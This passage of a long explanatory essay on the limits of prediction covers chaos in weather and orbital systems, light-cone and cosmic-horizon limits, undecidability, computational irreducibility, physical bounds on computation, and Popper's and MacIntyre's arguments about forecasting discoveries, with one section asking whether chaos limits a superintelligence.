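Hassanzadeh and colleagues urge caution for a different reason: they argue that networks of this kind lack the butterfly effect. They ran four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version but quickly in the 1-hour version, much as they do in physics-based models. The 1-hour version's forecasts were useful for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

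They attribute this to what the training data leave out. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true value. It had learned how the fast variables usually affect the slow ones, but not how rapidly errors grow in the fast ones. This improves its forecasts, but it also makes the growth of the network's errors a poor guide to how errors grow in the atmosphere.

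GraphCast also lacks the rapid early growth of errors. Vonich and Hakim took this as a hint that the real atmosphere may be more predictable than people think, but the work on Pangu-Weather suggests that the lack of early growth may come from the training data. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, and some large-scale patterns remain predictable for longer. That is plausible, but the experiment behind it has used only GraphCast to find the improved starting states.

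The disagreement is about whether the horizon is two weeks or more than four, and a year is far beyond either.

### Planets and black holes

Astronomy gave Laplace his best examples of prediction, but the solar system is chaotic too. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) cites Jacques Laskar's 1989 estimate that the solar system's Lyapunov time is about 5 million years. Because astronomers don't know the planets' orbits perfectly, they can predict them for only a few million years. For longer periods, they study many possible futures to see how often the orbits stay stable.

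Large gains in precision would extend predictions only modestly. Even if astronomers knew every planet's position to within a metre, an error growing at this rate would reach the distance from the earth to the sun after about 130 million years. Measuring to a millimetre would add only 35 million years. But between now and 2500, chaos increases an error by only about one part in ten thousand, so it does not prevent astronomers from predicting an eclipse that year.

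Three bodies of similar mass can be far less predictable. Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. The bodies move chaotically until one escapes. Newton's equations work equally well backwards in time, so the researchers ran each simulation until the escape and then in reverse. If the bodies didn't return to where they had started, numerical errors had made the calculation useless.

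At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the simulations failed. The share of failures, f, fell as the numerical error per step, ε, became smaller, but only very slowly:

f ≈ 1.4 × ε^0.029

Halving the number of failures takes about ten more decimal digits. The researchers applied this to three black holes, each as heavy as a million suns and about a parsec (3.3 light years) from the others. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths, and the Planck length is the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and gravity to break down. Setting ε to 10^−51 gives a failure rate of just under 5%, so a difference smaller than the Planck length changes the outcome for up to one in twenty of these systems.

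This estimate comes from a fitted curve, uses Newtonian gravity, and covers only systems with no overall rotation. Specifying a position more finely than the Planck length also may not have any physical meaning. If it doesn't, the obstacle for those systems is more than a lack of data, because the present would not contain the information that Newton's equations need.

Not every three-body system is so sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports 102,400 simulations whose starting positions all lay within about one Planck length of each other. Even at that scale, there were regular regions among the chaotic ones, where a tiny disturbance does not change the outcome. Predictability depends on where the system starts, as with the number 2/3 in the doubling sequence.

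### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that there are tasks at which no mind can be very good. By a superintelligence they mean a mind with as much computing power and memory as anyone cares to imagine, but one that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In a chaotic system, any uncertainty about the present grows exponentially.
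2. No physical mind can remove all its uncertainty, because instruments have finite precision and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales.
3. So beyond a certain time, no physical mind can reliably predict exactly what the system will do.
4. Planning requires prediction, so extra intelligence soon stops helping with tasks that depend on chaotic systems.

In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table (Heninger, 2023). Nobody can aim a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom, and even an uncertainty that small grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

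Heninger and Johnson also think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. They admit this is unsettled because, although individual neurons can behave chaotically, a more stable level of organisation in the brain might stop atomic disturbances from ever affecting what a person does.

The first three steps are sound as long as "exactly" stays in the conclusion. The three-body simulations illustrate Heninger and Johnson's concession about statistics. Boekholt and colleagues compared their least and most accurate sets of results and found that the same starting arrangement could last for very different times in each. Across all the arrangements, however, the lifetimes in the two sets were statistically indistinguishable. A mind that wanted to know how long such systems usually last would gain almost nothing from the extra precision.

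Heninger and Johnson say that some patterns may remain even where the statistics are also unpredictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

Step 4 is much weaker, because a mind that can intervene in a system doesn't have to predict what the system would do if left alone. Suppose someone wants the doubling sequence to alternate between 1/3 and 2/3, and starts it within a thousandth of 1/3. They can measure each number only to within a thousandth, so without intervention their forecast would be useless after about ten steps. But they can also nudge the number after every doubling to cancel the error they measure. No nudge has to be larger than three thousandths, and the nudges keep the sequence within a thousandth of the target forever, so they can foresee even the millionth number.

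Professional pinball players do something similar. Heninger describes how they catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on his essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, on the forum LessWrong objects that he has therefore found no limit on how well anyone can play. The commenter adds that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for example, use very fast but not very sophisticated control systems to contain extremely chaotic plasmas.

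*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply, adds that the same argument would also rule out human planning, yet people achieve a great deal by planning in a world full of chaotic systems. A superintelligence could do little better only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and chaos theory does not imply that they have.

Steering a chaotic system also has limits. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, one person calls chaotic systems "steerable systems" because a weak push can have a large effect. Another replies that steering requires continual intervention, since a chaotic system soon drifts away once the controller loses contact. The second commenter suggests that if human minds are chaotic in this way, a nature retreat might be enough to free someone from a manipulative machine's influence. Rival controllers can also undo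 each other's pushes.

Steering the weather remains mostly theoretical. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", the use of small, well-timed disturbances to divert dangerous weather. The researchers tested related methods in a highly simplified model and say that calculating the best disturbance in a full atmospheric model is impractical. According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), no earlier published study had applied the leading methods of this kind in a realistic simulation.

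Heninger and Johnson are right that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but we can infer much less from this about how powerful it would be. It could foresee many of the things it controlled, but it could not predict the exact course of any chaotic system it left alone.

### What has not arrived yet

Even perfect instruments would record only what had reached them. An event can be influenced only by what lies in its past light cone, the set of earlier events from which light or something slower could have reached it. Light travels about 26 billion km in a day, so anything within that distance of London now could in principle affect what happens there at this time tomorrow. To be certain of an event in London one day ahead, a forecaster would need to know the complete state of a sphere of that radius, which extends about as far as Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft.

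Nobody in London can have that information, because the latest news from the edge of the sphere is a day old. News of what is happening there now will arrive tomorrow, at the same moment as the event. Waiting shrinks the relevant sphere, but the forecaster's information stays incomplete until the event happens. After 12 hours the sphere is half as wide, and news from its edge is still 12 hours old. Observers further out can't help either, because their reports travel no faster than light.

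This limit doesn't depend on chaos, and it supports Ismael's point that something missing from a predictor's list of facts could always interfere. A forecast more than about four years ahead depends on a sphere of space that contains other stars.

Because of chaos, even feeble influences from far away can matter. On an idealised pinball table where the ball never stops, a disturbance might shift the ball by a distance 10²⁰ times smaller than an atom. At Heninger's rate of growth, the shift would be as large as an atom after about 29 bounces and as large as a disk after 12 more.

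For most questions people ask, however, the missing information makes no difference. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) argues that the influences that have significantly shaped the solar system and the galaxy come from matter, which moves far more slowly than light. The region that matters in practice is therefore much smaller than the light cone. A weather forecaster can ignore anything near Voyager 1, since nothing there is likely to change tomorrow's weather noticeably. The main exceptions are things that arrive at or near the speed of light. If a nearby star exploded, its radiation would reach the earth just as we first saw the explosion, though astronomers might have known from the star's age that it would explode eventually, without knowing when.

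### Evidence that disappears

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never reach us. Cosmologists call the boundary beyond which this happens the cosmic event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, which means light arriving now from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond it. Astronomers can see them as they were billions of years ago but will never see them as they are today.

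Some galaxies are so far away that light leaving them today will never reach Earth. If a star explodes in one of them today, no one here can ever observe it, though an observer close to it could. Astronomers can still be fairly confident that stars are exploding there. Such an explosion can't affect anything here, so failing to foresee it doesn't make predictions about events on Earth less accurate.

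In *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007), Krauss and Scherrer calculate that in about 100 billion years the expansion of the universe will have carried every galaxy outside our local group beyond the horizon, and that the light from those galaxies will eventually become too faint and stretched to detect. Astronomers will then see a single large galaxy, formed from the Milky Way, Andromeda and their neighbours, in otherwise empty space. Without distant galaxies to observe, they will have no direct evidence that the universe is expanding.

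The other evidence for the Big Bang will disappear too. The faint radiation left over from it will become about a trillion times weaker, and then, before the universe is 50 times its present age, the radiation's wavelength will be too long for it to pass through the thin gas between the stars. Today's proportions of light elements are also evidence of the early universe, but generations of stars will have destroyed most of the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and made so much new helium that the original amount will be hard to work out.

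These astronomers won't be able to infer from general relativity that the universe is expanding either. The theory implies that the universe must expand or contract only if matter fills it fairly evenly, and they will see a single galaxy surrounded by empty space. Krauss and Scherrer expect them to conclude that the universe is static, as most astronomers believed around 1900. The future astronomers could still work out from the ages of the stars that their galaxy had not existed forever.

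This assumes that the future astronomers have only their own observations. If records from our time survived, they could read about the expansion. It also assumes that the energy driving the expansion stays constant, as current evidence suggests. Observers in the distant past would have faced a similar limit. Krauss and Scherrer add that when the universe was a tenth of its present age, observers could not have detected that energy, which now makes up about 70% of the total, or known from their data that they were missing it.

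## How limited computation limits prediction

A mind with perfect data about the present would still have to work out what follows from that data. For some questions no general method exists, even with unlimited time, and for many others the method takes too long.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. A proof usually credited to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers shows that no method can do this for every program:

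1. Suppose there is a program H that always gets it right. Its input is the text of any program, together with the data that program will receive, and its output is "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Then someone could write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as data. D then does the opposite. It loops forever if the output of H is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs forever".
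3. Now run D on its own text. If H's output is "stops", D runs forever. If the output is "runs forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

D is a software version of the box that flashes whichever colour the predictor did not predict, except that it has no deadline.

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) gives an example of how powerful H would be. A program could search for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stop only if it found one. H could determine whether this program ever stops, and therefore whether the theorem is true, which nobody knew in 1990. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, so the program will never stop.

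Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that a program searching for a counterexample would run forever. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem, which rules out only a method that works for every program. For any single program, some method gives the right answer. If one method always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs forever", one of them is right about that program, although you may not know which.

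### A particle that computes

A question is undecidable if no method answers every case of it correctly. Moore showed that questions about the motion of a single particle can be undecidable.

He started with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, may change it, may change its own internal state, and moves one place left or right. Such a machine can carry out any computer program.

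Moore encoded the whole tape in the position of a particle. The symbols on one side of the machine become the digits of one coordinate, and those on the other side become the digits of a second. The particle flies upward through a flat plane at the point with these coordinates. Curved mirrors then stretch one coordinate and squeeze the other, which has the same effect as moving the tape by one place, and other reflections change the leading digits according to the machine's rules. The mirrors then send the particle back through the plane from below. Each crossing is one step of the computation, and the machine stops when the particle crosses a certain region of the plane.

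So no method can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever reach that region, even if the forecaster knows the starting point exactly. This limit does not come from chaos, because small errors in Moore's systems typically grow more slowly than exponentially. It can also be undecidable whether one of his systems is chaotic.

Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have linked undecidability to a growing number of physical systems. One of the simplest is a ball bouncing off fixed walls on a flat table. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that such a system can perform any computation that a computer can. If the computation ends, the ball hits a wall head-on and retraces its path, so it repeats the same motion forever. Otherwise, its path never repeats. A general method for telling whether the ball's path repeats would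 therefore solve the halting problem.

These systems are very unlike anything in a laboratory. Moore calls his "somewhat contrived", and the table that Miranda and Ramos designed has walls with infinitely many wiggles. Both need unlimited precision. In an apparatus a metre across, the 116th binary digit of the particle's position represents a distance smaller than the Planck length. If finer positions have no physical meaning, the particle's position can't encode an endless tape. A machine with a finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so someone who watched for long enough could always find out which.

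Undecidability also requires a question with no time limit. A forecaster with exact data can find where the particle will be after a million crossings by simulating them. Simulation can likewise answer any question about what will have happened by 2060 if the forecaster has the data and the laws, but the forecaster still has to finish the calculation before then.

### Processes without a shortcut

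Some processes, such as the doubling sequence or a single planet orbiting a star, have a formula that gives the answer at once. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* contrasts the planet's formula, which predicts a million orbits in one step, with processes that a computer has to run from beginning to end. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find the outcome than to run them step by step.

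His examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. If the first row has a single 1 among zeros, the next rows contain 11, 111, 1101 and 11111, and the pattern soon becomes intricate.

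Researchers have proved that rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) also reports Neary and Woods's proof that predicting rule 110 is "P-complete". A drastic shortcut for rule 110 would therefore provide one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

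*Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* defines a drastic shortcut as one that would let a parallel computer finish in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of steps. Computer scientists believe that some problems have no such shortcut, as *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) notes, but nobody has proved it.

Smaller speedups are possible. A computer can store a table of what every short block of cells does over ten steps, and then advance ten steps at a time. Some starting rows are also trivial to predict. For example, a row of zeros stays that way forever. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates the difficulty when it claims that finding a cell's value in rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence.

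Wolfram's wider claims are conjectures. He proposed, based on numerical experiments, that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that irreducible processes in nature explain why complex systems are so hard to understand. Even his favourite example, rule 30, has not been proved irreducible. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth cell in rule 30's central column takes work at least proportional to n.

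The overall proportion of black cells in the same column is easy to forecast. Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white, so a guess of "about half" would have been right to within a hundredth of a percentage point. But the announcement also offers a prize for a proof that the ratio of black to white cells tends to exactly 1.

### Exact answers to coarser questions

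In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse predictions that are exactly right. They divided an automaton's row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and searched for a rule that updates the coarse cells without error. Running the original for N steps and then simplifying the result must give the same row as simplifying first and running the coarse rule for one step.

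They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a group counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the groups follow rule 128, under which every run of ones loses a cell at each end at every step. We can therefore work out without a simulation that a run of 101 ones in the coarse pattern will shrink to a single one after 50 coarse steps.

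This is a good reply to anyone who thinks irreducibility makes a system unpredictable in every respect, but it is weaker than it first appears because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld considered rule 110 the only one of the 256 rules proven irreducible, because it can simulate any computer. Its only fully predictable coarse version was trivial. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but never appears afterwards, so a coarse cell that records its presence is always 0 from then on. Like knowing that the doubling sequence never reaches 1.5, this is real knowledge about the future, but it predicts very little of what the automaton will do. *Prediction* (2010) overstates the result in saying that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable.

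Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe a more substantial case, made by running rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells. The combined system is as irreducible as rule 110, yet a forecaster who cares only about the rule 128 half can predict it easily. They could not find coarse versions of the remaining 16 rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether the reason was a lack of computing power or something deeper.

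*Prediction* notes that each of the roughly 10^25 molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure in the office is still easy to predict.

### How complex a predictor has to be

A forecaster usually doesn't know the rule behind what it observes and must learn it from the data. Shane Legg studied this problem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors are programs that read the first n digits of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

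Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. For any predictor p, he constructs a sequence that p always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the digits before it. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p.

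Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p must then have a complexity above n. Since p is almost as complex as that sequence, its own complexity must be at least about n:

K(p) > n − c

Here K(p) is the complexity of p, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. It runs every program of length n or less and bases its prediction on one whose output matches the data so far. Some of those programs never produce an endless sequence, so the predictor must also contain the number of programs that do. Once that many have produced enough digits, it can stop running the others.

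His theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a billion random digits and then contains only zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes after the random digits end.

Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because no computer can run it. It uses all programs that fit the data so far, gives shorter ones more weight, and combines their predictions into a probability for the next digit. If a program could calculate these probabilities, another program could use them to always choose the less likely digit. The predictor would never learn the resulting sequence, which contradicts its ability to learn every sequence that a program can generate.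 The halting problem is another obstacle, because calculating the probabilities would require determining which candidate programs will never output another digit.

Computable approximations exist, and Legg mentions several that use methods of data compression. Each can learn some complex sequences but not others.

### How much computing physics allows

Legg gave his predictors unlimited time, but real computers have to obey the laws of physics. Seth Lloyd estimated what those laws allow in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change from one state to a completely distinguishable one. If each operation requires such a change, a computer with energy E can perform at most this many operations per second:

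2E / πħ

ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules if all its mass counts as energy, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Adding processors doesn't raise the limit, because dividing the energy among N of them makes each N times slower. Lloyd adds that nobody may ever get near this speed, and that real laptops are much slower partly because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their particles.

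In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2002) applied the same formula to all the matter in the observable universe. He calculated that this matter could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. By his generous estimate, all the computers built by then had together performed about 2 × 10^31 operations.

He also interprets 10^120 as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's whole history accurately. That is as many as all the matter in the universe could have performed in that time, so Laplace's demon could not do its calculation with a machine made from only part of the universe.

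Some physicists dispute the premise about energy. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical quantum systems that complete any number of operations in roughly the time Lloyd's formula allows for flipping one bit. He concludes that a limit on speed requires further assumptions, such as how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues instead that gravity lowers the limit for a one-kilogram computer by a factor of between a thousand and a billion. The figure of 10^120 is best read as a rough estimate that depends on its premises.

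Limited computation makes some questions that are answerable in principle infeasible to answer in practice. A machine with only 400 bits of memory, enough for about 50 characters of text, has 2.6 × 10^120 possible states, and it could in principle pass through nearly all of them before stopping or repeating itself. There are twice as many programs of up to 400 bits, so Legg's method of running them all is infeasible even for sequences with a complexity of only 400 bits.

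### Thirty branches, eighty steps

Suppose that a situation can develop in 30 ways at each step, and a forecaster wants to look 80 steps ahead. The number of possible paths is:

30^80 ≈ 1.5 × 10^118

This is about the size of a game of chess, with some 30 legal moves in a typical position and 80 turns. A computer that followed each path separately, using one operation per step, would need 1.2 × 10^120 operations, slightly more than Lloyd's limit for the universe. The next table assumes only one operation per path.

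| Computer | Operations | Complete steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All computers built by about 2001 | 2 × 10^31 | 21 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit, for a second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 34 |
| The same kilogram, for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 39 |
| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 81 |

Extra computing power extends a prediction very little, so the exact limit hardly matters. If the universe could perform a million times more operations than Lloyd estimates, the prediction would reach only four steps further.

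But good predictors don't list every path. Suppose each of the 80 steps is a throw of a 30-sided die, and we want to predict the total. There are still 10^118 paths, but only 2,321 possible totals. A computer can find the exact probability of every total with fewer than three million additions by keeping a running count of how many paths lead to each. Even when paths can't be grouped this way, a computer can estimate the probability of an event if it can draw paths at random with the right probabilities. A sample of 10,000 paths is usually enough to get within one percentage point, however many paths there are.

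A chess program can ignore any line of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. The standard method for this, alpha–beta pruning, still finds the best move. If it happened to try the best move first in every position, it would examine only about 2.4 × 10^59 of the 10^118 paths, which would take a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit about 14 years. Real programs also estimate how good a position is without playing the game to the end.

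*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses chess to argue that exponential branching would leave a superintelligence only modestly better than people at prediction. In 100 test positions, the program Stockfish was as likely to find the best move after examining 2^23 positions (about eight million) as after examining 2^30 (about a billion). The paper concludes that more search brings diminishing returns. However, the same result shows that good play requires examining only a negligible fraction of the possible continuations. The best moves were also determined by a longer Stockfish search, so the test could not detect anything that Stockfish tends to overlook. The paper mentions that another program, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish heavily.

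The bound still rules out prediction when the possibilities far outnumber 10^120 and there is no way to prune them or group them together. A combination lock with 100 wheels and 30 letters on each has about 5 × 10^147 settings. Suppose only one setting opens it and wrong settings give no clue. A computer made from all the matter in the observable universe, trying a new setting with every operation since the Big Bang, would almost certainly not have found the right one by now.

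An election in 2060 has too many possible histories for any computer to list, but most differences between those histories, such as what one voter eats for breakfast in 2041, do not affect who wins. The forecaster has to work out which differences do.

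## Whether future discoveries can be predicted

An election in 2060 could depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Laplace's demon could calculate what every future scientist will think, but a finite forecaster would have to come up with the idea behind a discovery before predicting it. The best-known argument that this makes history unpredictable is in Karl Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

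### Popper's argument

Popper used "historicism" for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell the future from them, such as Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, Popper thought his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and that he could now refute it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lays out the refutation in five steps. The first three are:

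1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper then infers that no theory of history could predict events as theoretical physics does, and that historicism therefore has an impossible aim.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx had the further problem that his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read them, learn where their system was weak and change it. A pollster's published forecast can similarly keep some voters at home, but Marx, unlike the pollster, had not allowed for this effect.

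Popper's conclusion is narrower than step 3 suggests. He wrote in the same preface that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. An economist can still predict what a particular tax cut would do over the next year, barring catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his related distinction between conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") and unconditional ones ("Y will happen"). He thought scientific laws support long-range unconditional predictions only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Modern society isn't such a system, but the solar system is close enough to one for astronomers to predict eclipses.

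So the argument has to be applied to each event separately. It gives almost no reason to doubt a forecast of an eclipse in 2500, but considerable reason to doubt a forecast of when a machine will outperform all experts.

The first premise is also partly a forecast. Knowledge has strongly influenced history so far, but Popper's argument assumes that it will continue to, and he himself warned that a trend isn't a law and can reverse when conditions change. Eerik Lagerspetz, in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004), reconstructs the argument and defends it against some critics, but concludes that it rests on a weak form of historicism. That seems fair, but it weakens the argument only a little, because anyone who denies that discoveries will keep changing history is making a much bolder forecast than Popper did.

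### MacIntyre's wheel

Popper's short argument for the second premise is that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it wasn't a logical proof. The proof he had in mind came from his work on whether a predictor can predict its own future results.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a story in *After Virtue* (1981) to illustrate why an invention can't be predicted in detail before it is made. In the Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, with some difficulty, the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because he has just invented it by describing it.

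MacIntyre concluded, in a passage that Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, quotes, that predicting radical conceptual innovation is "itself conceptually incoherent". His argument goes like this:

1. To predict a particular invention, a forecaster has to say what it is.
2. If the invention consists of a radically new concept, saying what it is requires having that concept.
3. Once the forecaster has the concept, the invention is no longer in the future.

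The wheel suits this argument especially well because most of the difficulty in inventing it was having the idea. With many other inventions, the idea comes early and making it work takes decades. Ballor was responding to a speech in which Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. As he says, these weren't radically new concepts, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Gates could describe a computer that understands speech without knowing how to build a good one.

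The argument also allows for a good deal of social science. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, took MacIntyre's position at the time to imply that social science could never exist, and rejected the position for that reason. By the time of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre accepted that much of social life is predictable, including timetables and statistical regularities, and that a discovery nobody could predict may still be easy to explain afterwards.

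*Destructive Creation, Creative Destruction and the Paradox of Innovation Science* (Cao, Chen and Evans, 2022) describes a paradox in which innovation stops producing novelty once it becomes predictable. Suppose chemists had a reliable method for predicting next year's discoveries in their field. They would use it to make those discoveries this year, and next year's discoveries would be whatever the method had missed.

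### What forecasters did and did not foresee

A forecaster can try to predict what a discovery will consist of, whether anyone will make it, when, or what effects it will have. MacIntyre's argument concerns only the first of these, and past forecasts show that a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

In June 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton wrote to the journal *Nature* that television, which he called "distant electric vision", was probably achievable with a beam of cathode rays at each end, one to scan the scene and one to draw the picture. He added that the transmitter would be the hard part, and that perhaps no photoelectric effect then known would be adequate. One of the two systems the BBC used when it opened its television service in November 1936 worked broadly in this way. Campbell-Swinton had foreseen the design and identified the main obstacle,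 but he did not know what would overcome it and gave no date.

**Spaceflight.** In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed, v, to the speed of its exhaust, u, and its mass with and without fuel:

v = u ln(m_full / m_empty)

A rocket with exhaust at 4 km/s must start out about 7.4 times as heavy as it ends up to reach about 8 km/s, roughly the speed of a low orbit, even without gravity or air resistance. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, as the upper stages of the Apollo moon rocket later did. But he could not have predicted from the rocket equation that the first satellite would fly in 1957, or that governments would develop the necessary rockets as weapons.

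Arthur C. Clarke did nearly as well with communications satellites. In 1945 he proposed three stations that would circle the earth once a day, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, and relay radio and television to the whole world. He thought this might be half a century away, but the first satellite reached such an orbit 19 years later. Clarke's stations had living quarters for a crew, whereas the real satellites were small unmanned machines that used transistors, which nobody had invented when he wrote.

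**Nuclear energy.** By 1908, the chemist Frederick Soddy knew that radioactive elements contain enormous amounts of energy. He thought that people who could release it would be able to thaw the poles and "make the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden". The chapter *The Perils of Prediction* includes this forecast with many less successful ones. Soddy was right that people would find a way to use the energy, but he was much too hopeful about the effects. He also didn't know the method, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

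H. G. Wells, who had read Soddy, wrote a novel in 1914 in which a scientist works out how to release atomic energy in 1933. In September of the real 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. The first reactor ran nine years later. Wells's date was a lucky guess, and he wrongly imagined that atomic bombs would go on exploding for days. Rutherford knew far more physics than Wells but lacked the concept of a chain reaction, and his public forecast helped to make itself false by prompting Szilard to think of it.

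*The Perils of Prediction* includes several forecasts in which the concept was sound but the date or the effects were wrong. In 1910, Thomas Edison expected electric vehicles to use more electricity than lighting within 15 years. He was predicting the spread of an existing machine, and he misjudged its competitor, the petrol car. Another forecast, from 1966, was that there would be moon bases and passenger rockets to the moon by 1980. A third comes from Winston Churchill, who predicted in his 1932 essay *Fifty Years Hence* that people would grow a chicken breast without the rest of the chicken. Singapore became the first country to approve the sale of such meat in 2020.

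These examples show that a forecaster can foresee an invention, and roughly how it will work, without already having made it. They don't show how often such forecasts succeed, because people remember Campbell-Swinton for being right, and a chapter on the perils of prediction naturally collects failures. Statistical records of technology forecasts, discussed later, are a better guide to success rates.

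Forecasters can sometimes predict the full content of a discovery. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unseen planet must be to explain the odd motion of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune close to the predicted place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Popper was fond of this example as a test of Newton's theory. It poses a problem for his second premise, because astronomers gained new knowledge in 1846 that two of them had predicted by rational methods. Popper could reply that the calculation was the real discovery, but if every successful prediction of a discovery counts as the discovery itself, no example could count against the premise.

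### Is the premise true by definition?

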